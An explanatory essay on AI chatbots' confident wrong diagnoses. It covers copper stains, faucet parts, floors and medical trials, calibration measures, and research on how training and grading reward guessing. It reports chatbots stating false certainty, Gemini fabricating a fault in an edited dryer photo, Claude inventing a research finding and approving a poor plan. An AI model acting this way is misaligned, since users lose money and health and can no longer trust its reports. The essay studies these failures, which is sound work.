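# Confident wrong diagnoses from AI chatbots and why users keep trusting them

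## A wrong diagnosis at home, and three ways belief in it can last

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to diagnose everyday problems like a stained sink, a refrigerator that stays warm or a rash that has spread. The reply often names one cause and presents it as fact. Some of these replies are wrong, but they read much like the correct ones. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), reported that AI tools may now hallucinate less (produce fewer false or invented statements), but that the remaining errors come in polished and very confident language. Researchers want to know how a system comes to sound certain of a wrong cause. They also want to know whether users keep believing the answer, or the chatbot, after seeing the error, and if so why.

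Every chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train to continue text. They first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a "base model" that will continue almost any passage. In post-training, developers give the base model example answers, then reward the kinds of output they want, until it behaves like an assistant that answers users. When someone describes a stain to the finished chatbot, it has the description, perhaps a photo, and the patterns it learned in training. It can't run a tap or send a water sample to a laboratory.

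### Blue-green stains and a fitting at the well

In a hypothetical case, a family on a private well finds blue-green stains in the bathroom sink and asks a chatbot for the cause. The chatbot answers that copper is leaching from a fitting at the well and recommends replacing the fitting. It mentions no other cause and no test. The family pays for a new fitting, but the stains return some weeks later. The true cause is acidic water, which is dissolving the copper pipes inside the house.

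The chatbot in this story correctly identifies copper but is wrong about where it comes from. Copper does leave blue-green stains, generally starting at 1.0 milligram per litre, according to the Vermont Department of Health's *What You Need to Know About Copper in Drinking Water*. But groundwater seldom contains that much copper. Maine CDC's *Copper* describes only trace amounts in Maine's groundwater and attributes excess levels to soft, acidic water corroding copper pipes. UMass Amherst's *Copper in Private Drinking Water Wells* and the State of Connecticut's *copper in private well water* also attribute most of the contamination to plumbing. Water with a pH below 7 is acidic and tends to corrode metal, and acidic groundwater is common. In Pennsylvania, about 60% of the wells, springs and cisterns that serve individual homes have corrosive water, according to Penn State Extension's *Corrosive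 Water Problems*. UMass Amherst adds that an ion-exchange water softener can make the water more corrosive, but a homeowner might never think to mention one to the chatbot.

Water that stands in a copper pipe overnight keeps picking up metal as the pipe corrodes, so the first glass in the morning contains the most copper. After the tap has run for a while, the level drops because the water has spent less time in the pipes. UMass Amherst describes a two-bottle test based on this difference. After the water has stood for at least six hours, the owner fills one bottle with the first water from the tap (the "first-draw" sample), lets the tap run for a minute, and fills the other (the "flushed" sample). Much more copper in the first-draw sample points to the household plumbing. Nearly equal amounts point to a source outside the house, such as the well pump, or to the well water itself.

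So the fitting at the well was the less likely of two possible causes, and a cheap test could have distinguished them before anyone bought a part. For the same stain, *My Water Stains Plumbing Fixtures Blue or Blue-Green*, a symptom chart from the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, names copper as the likely problem, lists further clues to look for (a metallic taste, a blue-green cast to the water, water that is corrosive or naturally soft), and gives a way to confirm it, none of which the chatbot's reply did.

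The mistake could also harm the family's health, because corrosive water dissolves lead from the solder in older copper plumbing. People can't see or taste lead at harmful levels. Penn State Extension cites a survey of private water systems in Pennsylvania in which about 20% had dangerous amounts of dissolved lead. A family that believes it has fixed the problem at the well has no reason to test the kitchen tap for lead.

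### Confidence, trust and reliance

People use the word "confidence" for three different quantities, which causes much confusion. Internal confidence is the probability of being right that a researcher can read from a model's output probabilities or inner states. Stated confidence is what the answer expresses, in a number or in words such as "definitely" and "probably". Perceived confidence is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right. In the plumbing case, the three might differ widely. The model might give the well fitting only a slightly higher probability than the house pipes but leave "probably" out of its reply, and the family could take the diagnosis as settled fact.

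Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Because calibration is measured over many answers, one wrong diagnosis can't establish that a model is badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy over a set of answers. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gives an extreme example from a version of Gemini, Google's chatbot, that has since been replaced several times. In a game resembling Pictionary, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It identified 0.93 on average, and afterwards estimated its score at 14.40.

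Trust is a user's attitude, the expectation that the assistant will be right, while reliance is the behaviour of adopting its answer or acting on it. The two usually occur together, but a sceptical homeowner may replace the fitting anyway because it is cheap, and a trusting one may never replace it. Overreliance is adopting the answer when it is wrong, as the family did.

The family finally learned that the diagnosis was wrong through ground-truth feedback, meaning evidence from outside the conversation about whether the answer was right. Returning stains are slow and ambiguous feedback, and a laboratory report on two bottles would have been much better.

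### Some documented cases

Published stories of this sort are anecdotes, so they can't show how often chatbots get a diagnosis wrong. People write up the answers that were expensively or comically wrong, and rarely the ones that correctly identified a worn washer. The stories can show how people discover an error and what they do afterwards.

The most detailed example concerns a bathtub faucet in Florida. In *Artificial stupidity meets the bathtub faucet*, a blog post from December 2025, Greenspun describes trying to replace a failed cartridge, the removable valve inside a faucet. He sent ChatGPT a photo of the top of the cartridge. ChatGPT identified the faucet with "100% certainty" and recommended cartridges from the brand Pfister. These were plastic and had no splines, the teeth around the top of the stem that grip the handle. When Greenspun pointed this out, ChatGPT recommended another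 Pfister cartridge, this one for a sink. He managed to pull the old cartridge out and sent a photo of it, and ChatGPT gave another answer, which he judged obviously false.

Greenspun then went to a plumbing supply shop, where the man at the counter quickly found a web page from a different maker, Phylrich, with dimensions that matched. Greenspun asked ChatGPT whether it was sure the part wasn't a Phylrich 10240. ChatGPT replied that the Phylrich part had 12 points, but Phylrich's own page lists 16. From close-up photos of the old cartridge and the handle, ChatGPT counted 20 splines, while Greenspun counted 16. It kept recommending a Pfister. He also tried Grok, which did a little better and suggested Phylrich, but he could find no faucets matching the model names it gave. When he pushed back, Grok switched to Newport Brass or Jaclo, and then, after he gave it a photo of the complete cartridge,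 to American Standard or Pfister.

Greenspun bought two Phylrich cartridges for $155, and they fit and worked perfectly, but he still didn't know what faucet he owned. Phylrich's customer service looked at a photo and replied that the company had never made one like it. ChatGPT then offered an explanation he found plausible, that many brands bought their valves from the same suppliers and his faucet was probably a private-label or discontinued model. The same answer still gave the number of splines as 20. Greenspun had caught the chatbot's errors as they came and bought the cartridges on a shop assistant's word, yet he kept asking ChatGPT questions and gave it credit for an answer that made sense to him.

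The error is less clear-cut in the Daily Tribune's *Payback time, Claude*, a humorous column published in the Philippines in May 2026. The columnist's misting nozzles drizzled, and he wanted more water pressure without paying for the electricity to run a pump. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, called his reasoning sound and answered his many questions about valves while he built a pressure tank from a four-litre steel container. Once the tank was in place, the nozzles worked worse than before. A tank of trapped air can store a water supply's existing pressure, but adding pressure takes a pump. The columnist later saw a commercial tank in a shop with the same valves already fitted. He asked Claude why it had not told him from the start that such tanks existed, and whether buying one would have spared him the trouble. Claude agreed that it would have. He plays the dialogue for laughs, so the exact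 wording deserves little weight, and he concedes that Claude "never technically lied". By his account, it encouraged a poor plan at every step and never told him early on to buy the proper equipment.

*When AI Guesses Wrong, Floors Pay the Price* (2026), from the cleaning trade magazine Cleanfax, collects the experience of three floor-care specialists. One of them, Bill Luallen, said that customers photograph a floor, an AI tool labels it terrazzo or something else, and they follow the matching procedure, sometimes damaging the floor. Andy Bayler, who works for the flooring manufacturer Tarkett, described someone in charge of a resilient floor (the family that includes vinyl and rubber) with "terrazzo" in its product name. This person asked an AI tool how to maintain terrazzo, bought diamond pads, and ground the surface beyond repair. The advice may well have suited real terrazzo, so the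 product name and the question are partly to blame. Luallen also mentioned a calcite-based stone that someone had misidentified and a contractor then cleaned with acid, which dissolves calcite.

In all these floor cases, the damage exposed the error. The accounts are second-hand and say little about what the owners did next, and specialists hear mostly from people whose floors have gone wrong. In one suggestive case, though, a caller had found his own reason to believe an AI tool that recommended window cleaner for carpet stains. He told Bayler that he had accepted the remedy because a father in the film *My Big Fat Greek Wedding* uses Windex on everything.

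In only one story did a customer stick with the diagnosis after seeing strong evidence against it. Attack of the Fanboy's *A mechanic says a customer countered a quote with AI instructions* (2026) retells a video by a mechanic named Micah, whose customer brought in a tractor that wouldn't start. Micah found that the top end of the engine had blown apart, and he sent the customer photos and a quote. The customer rejected the quote and sent back instructions, apparently from Grok or ChatGPT, for repairing the electrical system. Micah's tests had found no electrical fault, and the instructions included replacing parts the tractor doesn't have. When Micah pointed to the photos again, the customer replied that he had already given them to the chatbot and it still found an electrical issue. He decided to take the tractor elsewhere. The story comes only from the mechanic, and the outlet could not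 verify the customer's side.

If the story is true, the customer did check the diagnosis, but with the same chatbot that had made it, which is a poor way to find out whether it was wrong. TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* retells a Reddit post in which such a check produced false evidence. A user uploaded a photo of the inside of a broken dryer, and Gemini reported a break in the heating element. The user couldn't see one and asked for an arrow pointing to it. Gemini returned an altered photo, with an arrow pointing to a broken coil that the original did not show. Commenters explained that this kind of image tool regenerates the whole picture when it adds an arrow, so it can draw in the fault too. This user noticed, but someone less familiar with the inside of the dryer might have taken the new picture as proof and ordered a heating element.

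Chatbots also diagnose household problems correctly, sometimes when a professional has not. On the GiveSendGo fundraising page *The HandAIMan Show & Blog*, a man renovating three neglected houses says a plumber told him his well pump was surely ruined after years of running dry. He says Lumo, a chatbot from the email company Proton, then gave him steps for priming the pump, and it ran. A fundraising page is weak evidence, but the story is plausible, and a user with that experience has a reason to ask a chatbot again.

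### Belief, trust and reliance after the error

"People keep trusting the chatbot" can mean at least three things, and it could be true of one and false of the others.

Belief in the diagnosis may last. In the plumbing case, this would mean that the family still thinks something is wrong at the well after reading the laboratory report. The tractor owner is the documented example, if Micah's account is fair.

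The family may fully accept that the pipes were to blame and still trust the chatbot to be right about the refrigerator. This can be reasonable, because an assistant that is right nine times in ten will still fail sometimes, and a sensible user who sees one failure trusts it a little less and keeps using it. How much less they should trust it depends on how often it is right about that kind of question, which most users have no way of knowing. Bayler compared the process to a casino, where after a few lucky results the customer decides that the tool is foolproof. A user can also lose some trust in one chatbot but very little in chatbots generally, as apparently happened to the man with the well pump. After Claude made mistakes with his car, he turned to ChatGPT, and by his own account he and ChatGPT almost destroyed the transmission.

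The last of the three is reliance, which means adopting the assistant's next answer. Asking another question isn't enough. Reliance can fall while trust holds, for instance when the next question involves gas or mains electricity and the family calls a professional regardless. It can also survive a loss of trust because, unlike a plumber, the chatbot is free and available at midnight. Greenspun asked ChatGPT many questions after its first failure but bought none of the parts it recommended, so counting his messages would overstate his reliance.

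Researchers therefore need to measure each of the three separately. A researcher can ask people what caused the stains, ask how often they expect the assistant to be right, and then watch whether they take its advice on a new problem.

All of this assumes that the user discovered the error. Many errors go unnoticed, and a person who still trusts a chatbot after one of those isn't doing so despite the evidence. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had written himself. Claude said the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was a qualitative analysis of poems from community workshops, had nothing to do with memory, and didn't contain the figure. He caught the error only because the paper was his, and he remarks that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel as though someone has checked it.

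*How wrong AI can be* (McMillan, 2026), a letter to a Rhode Island newspaper, describes the same situation with two people. McMillan texted her niece a find-the-differences puzzle and immediately got back a list of fifteen items from an AI tool. The first six were wrong, and McMillan found none of the fifteen precisely accurate. The niece had apparently sent the list without checking it against the pictures. If McMillan hadn't checked it either, the niece would have had another good experience with the tool. Axios describes the same thing on a larger scale, with convincing false answers getting past users, who are less likely to catch AI's mistakes the more they trust it.

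This happens easily with household faults, because they come and go for reasons that have nothing to do with the repair. Suppose the family with the stained sink fits the new part at the well and scrubs the basin on the same weekend. The basin stays clean for a while. If they move house before the stains return, or start running the tap each morning for some unrelated reason, they will remember the chatbot as having found the fault the first time they asked.

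## How a chatbot settles on the wrong cause

The family with the stained sink told the chatbot only that the stains were blue-green and that the house was on a private well. The chatbot named a cause without asking what the pipes were made of or whether the stains were worse at some taps than at others. A plumber who heard only those two facts over the phone would probably ask a question before ordering a part.

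A language model writes its reply a piece at a time, drawing each piece from a range of likely ones. When several causes fit the description, it will sometimes name a less likely one. The rest of the reply then continues from that cause and explains why it is to blame. Newer "reasoning" models write out some working before they answer, which gives them a chance to compare causes, but the working can only use facts that somebody has supplied.

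### The odds before and after a test

The stained sink in the description is good evidence of copper, but it doesn't help identify the source if corroding house pipes and a corroding fitting at the well would stain the sink equally often. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the sink, the pipes are 20 times as likely a source of copper as the fitting. The odds after an observation are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the observation is under one cause as under the other. Here the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 20 to 1.

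Suppose someone takes a water sample at the well head, just past the fitting, and the laboratory finds no copper in it. This is expected if the pipes are the source, but would take a fluke or a laboratory error if the fitting is. Say the result would turn up in 95% of cases where the pipes are to blame and 5% of cases where the fitting is, making it 19 times as likely if the pipes are to blame. The odds that the pipes are responsible then rise to 380 to 1, which raises the probability from about 95% to about 99.7%.

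The opposite result, copper at the well head, would have mattered even more. On the same assumptions, it would have divided the odds by 19, leaving them roughly even. The family would then have had good reason to suspect the fitting, which they didn't have when they bought the new one.

The wording of a chatbot's reply can't show which cause is right. The reply might accurately describe how water dissolves copper from a fitting, but the same description applies to copper pipes, so it doesn't make the fitting a more likely source than the pipes. ChatGPT's "100% certainty" about Greenspun's faucet didn't make its diagnosis more likely either, because it added no new observation.

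### Why training and grading reward a guess

A refrigerator that stays warm is harder to diagnose than the sink because there are more possible causes, and even the most likely one may be far from certain. Suppose a failed fan is the most likely cause, with a probability of 40%. A careful assistant might say it doesn't know yet. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and grade language models in ways that reward guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

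Their argument starts with the first pass over text, called pretraining. One might expect a model that developers had fitted only to true statements to write only true statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that in general it won't. They imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and use the language model to sort the pile, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then show that:

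error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

The two terms at the end are often small. There are 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday, and pretraining tends to leave a model well calibrated, at least in the weak sense the proof needs. So if a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will write a lot of false ones. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

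Plenty of pages explain copper stains, so general knowledge about them is more like knowing a capital than a birthday. But the right diagnosis depends on the state of the family's own pipes, which no training text describes and the family didn't mention. The proof by Kalai and colleagues explains invented birthdays better than this kind of misdiagnosis, because their definition of an error covers only what someone could judge from the question and the answer. It excludes, for example, the case of a user who asks about phones, means land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones.

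The other half of the argument, about grading, applies to the sink more directly. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". With a 40% chance of being right, a guess about the refrigerator earns 0.4 points on average and abstention earns 0. Guessing would still be the better policy at 4%. If a wrong answer cost 3 points, the same guess would earn 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, and the model would do better to abstain. At that price, a guess pays only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a slip, because its own formula gives 3.)

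Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Asking for clarification also earns nothing, so on such a test, a chatbot that responded to the stained sink by asking about the pipes would score zero, the same as one that wrongly blamed the fitting. A chatbot that guessed that the pipes were the cause would score a point.

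Benchmark scores affect the finished chatbot because developers use them to choose among training data, methods and models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument in Nature, gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

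The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, because some of the discarded answers had been right. A developer who cared mainly about the accuracy score would therefore have left the safeguard out.

### Doubts about the grading argument

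Showing that guessing is the best policy under a grading scheme does not prove that the scheme made models guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but includes no experiment to separate them.

Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models saved before and after post-training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made the post-trained models invent many more, but had no such effect on the base models. A reward for answers that look well supported would produce this pattern. But Naboulsi had predicted, before running the tests, that the rise would be largest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. Simple compliance with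 the request for sources could also explain the results. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward causes the inventions is "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

Post-training may also teach models to sound confident. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If so, a model could learn to sound sure that the fan has failed even if every benchmark gave credit for "I don't know".

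Some researchers think hallucinations have a more basic cause than incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The 2025 paper gives the example of a system that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would avoid misleading the family about their sink only by giving them no help with it. For an assistant that people want to use, the practical issue is how often it should abstain.

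A model may also give an answer despite carrying signs that it lacks one. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs in ten fairly small open models. Just before each model began its reply, they compared its score for the likeliest opening of an answer with its score for the likeliest opening of an "I don't know". When they paired an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the gap between the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time. However, the models still favoured giving an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

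Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the order in which parts of the model act. Parts in the earlier layers push towards answering, and parts in later layers push towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the result. They call this a failure "of control rather than of knowledge". This fits the grading argument, since training that never rewards abstention might leave the later push weak, but they did not test what caused the imbalance. The finding also explains wrong answers only when the model has detected that something is missing. In the sink example, a model might treat the question as answerable, because "copper from the fitting" is a sensible reply.

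### Where the Oxford trial lost the diagnosis

The best measurements of everyday diagnosis come from medicine. A patient describing a headache, like a homeowner describing a stain, doesn't know which details matter. The comparison has limits, because a chatbot's training text probably includes far more careful writing about headaches than about well fittings.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever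 they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

Working alone from the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing an action, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

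The transcripts show that part of the loss happened before participants made any decision. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition when given the whole scenario and when talking with a participant.

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to the model's questions. In the other nine, the participant never mentioned any more symptoms.

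The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("Saudi Arabia" in one of them) and built its answer around it. The words "private well" could have steered the answer given to the family with the sink in the same way. In the most alarming example, two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

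The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but participants included one in their final answer only about half as often. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were shorter, at 1.33 conditions, and hardly more accurate, at 38.7%. The typical failure in this trial was therefore that participants got a short list of right and wrong conditions and couldn't tell which was which, rather than that they got one wrong diagnosis presented as fact. To tell the conditions apart, they would have needed, like the family, a fact that was likely if one condition was the cause and unlikely if any of the others was.

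The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them will do better. The participants were also acting out a written case. Someone with a real headache can notice things that the scenario leaves out, and may try harder to get the answer right.

### What the 80% failure rate measures

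Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested newer models without involving untrained users. They used 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case begins with a patient's history, then adds examination findings and test results, with questions along the way. The early questions ask for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Later questions ask which tests to order, what the final diagnosis is and how to treat it.

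The study covered 21 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-Mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 4.5 Opus
- Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.0 Pro
- DeepSeek's V3 and R1
- xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, a report that originated at the Washington Post, said that the models jumped to conclusions and "got it wrong 80% of the time". That figure applies only to the differential diagnosis questions, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. The study did not find that four in five diagnoses were wrong, as many readers will have assumed. The differential diagnosis questions were select-all-that-apply, and a model passed only if it included every correct condition and no incorrect one. A model that named four of five correct conditions failed, just like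 a model that named none.

The models looked much better on the study's other measures. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, depending on the model, and final diagnosis had the lowest failure rate of any question type. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, said the models' final diagnoses were correct more than 90% of the time when the models had all the relevant information. Accuracy on the differential questions was only about 8 percentage points below the study's baseline question type, so many of the failed lists were presumably close to complete.

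Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", while clinicians keep several possibilities open. This fits the chatbot in the plumbing case, but the 80% figure is weak evidence for their conclusion. A list with one condition too many counts as a failure, just as a list with only one condition does. Questions with many correct options are also harder to get entirely right, so the scoring may account for some of the gap between the early and late stages. The study had no comparison group of clinicians, who might also have failed many questions under the same rule.

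The researchers also switched off web search and any optional reasoning setting, so a paying user of the same models might have got better answers. Models built for reasoning scored 0.76, against 0.67 for the others, on a composite scale that gives higher scores for consistent performance across the five types of question. All the newest models in the study now have successors.

Models score much better when the grading is more lenient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study from African primary care, graded the quality of a model's reasoning rather than requiring a perfect list of diagnoses. Reviewers found strong, well-reasoned consideration of the alternatives in 83% of its outputs. However, the model worked from notes written by clinicians, who had already chosen what to record. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also finds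 that newer models are better at listing possible diagnoses.

Results still vary considerably between chatbots. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, Grok put the correct diagnosis first in 13 of 15 cases of childhood rash, Gemini in 12 and ChatGPT in 9. Each chatbot answered each case only once, so their ranking could easily change in a second run. But at least one of the three missed in 9 of the 15 cases, so the answer a parent gets could depend on which chatbot they use.

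### The questions a chatbot doesn't ask

Lack of medical knowledge explains few of the stronger models' errors. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified the causes of 928 wrong answers about patients with digestive symptoms. Although the models tested are several generations old, missing knowledge accounted for none of the errors by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and for 4.2% of those by GPT-4o. Most errors came from ignoring or misreading an important clue in the case description. A homeowner's message may not contain the clue at all, in which case the chatbot has to ask for it.

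Asking whether the stains are worse at taps that stand unused overnight would help tell the two causes apart, for the same reason that the two-bottle test works. If a yes were three times as likely with bad pipes as with a bad fitting (another illustrative figure), it would raise the odds of bad pipes from 20:1 to 60:1. That is weaker evidence than the laboratory test, but it is free. Asking about the stain's colour would not help, because both causes produce the same colour.

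Doctors get this kind of information by interviewing patients, who often don't know which symptoms are important, and Bean and colleagues conclude that chatbots for patients will need a similar skill. Another study, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer, suggests that chatbots rarely asked for more information in early 2025. Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, and his colleagues put 250 health questions to five chatbots and judged about half of the answers correct. The chatbots refused to answer only twice. Tiller said it was extremely rare for one to admit that it lacked the information to respond, or to challenge the question. Many of his questions were on disputed topics, such as whether 5G causes cancer, where a follow-up question would have been little use, so the study is better evidence that chatbots rarely decline to answer than that they rarely ask for more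 information.

OpenAI has since worked with more than 250 physicians on its models' health answers, partly to make follow-up questions more likely. It will take another trial with human participants to find out whether this improves the diagnoses people end up with. Bean and colleagues also ran their experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients also did well on different scenarios from the real people.

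## How far a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

Even without asking about the pipes, the chatbot could have told the family how likely its diagnosis was to be right. If it had given the well fitting a 40% chance, they might have tested the water before buying anything. Such a number helps only if the chatbot is well calibrated and tends to give higher numbers to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Language models often do badly at both.

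### Scoring confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The error is the average gap, with fuller bins counting for more:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

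The Brier score does without bins. The researcher counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, subtracts that outcome from the confidence, and squares the difference:

Brier score = average over all answers of (confidence − outcome)²

On both measures, 0 is perfect and a higher number is worse.

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 household diagnoses. It gives 10 at 95% confidence and gets 7 right, and gives the other 10 at 75% and gets 6 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.15. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 75%, they add 0.0625 and 0.5625. The total is 7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025 + 6 × 0.0625 + 4 × 0.5625 = 5.35, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.2675. The three mistakes made at 95% account for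 just over half of that score.

This chatbot could eliminate its calibration error without getting any better at diagnosis. It got 13 of the 20 diagnoses right, so if it had stated 65% confidence in every one, its confidence would have matched its accuracy exactly. But the sink, the refrigerator and the rash would then all have had the same number, and users couldn't have used the numbers to decide which diagnosis to check.

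A more useful chatbot with the same 13 right answers might get nine of ten diagnoses right at 90% confidence and four of ten right at 40%. Its calibration error is also 0, but users can tell from its low confidence where most of the mistakes are. The table compares the three chatbots. The last column gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

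| Chatbot | Confidence and results | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on ten (7 right), 75% on ten (6 right) | 0.20 | 0.2675 | 0.55 |
| B | 65% on all twenty (13 right) | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on ten (9 right), 40% on ten (4 right) | 0 | 0.1650 | 0.77 |

Chatbot C has a better Brier score than chatbot B because its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, but the two have the same calibration error. Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model's confidence is above or below its accuracy, so a model that is too cautious can score as badly as one that is too sure.

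### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers seldom publish the base versions of their commercial chatbots, so researchers mostly measure the effect of post-training on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six of these with their base versions. The models answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D.

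The researchers ran each model in three ways: the base version with a plain prompt, the post-trained version with the same prompt, and the post-trained version in the chat format people normally use, where hidden markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Calibration error, post-trained in chat |
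|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

(The figure in brackets is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

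Post-training and the chat format together made all six models more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, the calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points, from about 0.06 to 0.22. Post-training accounted for 13.1 of those points and the chat format for 2.7. The average Brier score also rose, from 0.15 to 0.23, despite the higher accuracy.

Post-training worsened calibration much more in some models than in others. Llama 3.1 (70B) was still fairly well calibrated afterward. Gemma 3 (4B) ended up with a calibration error of 0.42, about what a model would get if it were almost certain of every answer but right only 58% of the time. In each family, the larger model had the smaller error after post-training, which is some reason to hope that the biggest commercial models do better.

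### The same answer from the model and from the user

Users usually can't see output probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, using three methods. In one, they asked the model whether an answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to the word "true", which is still a form of internal confidence. In the other two, the model stated its confidence, either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". With each method, the post-trained models were again worse calibrated on average than the base models.

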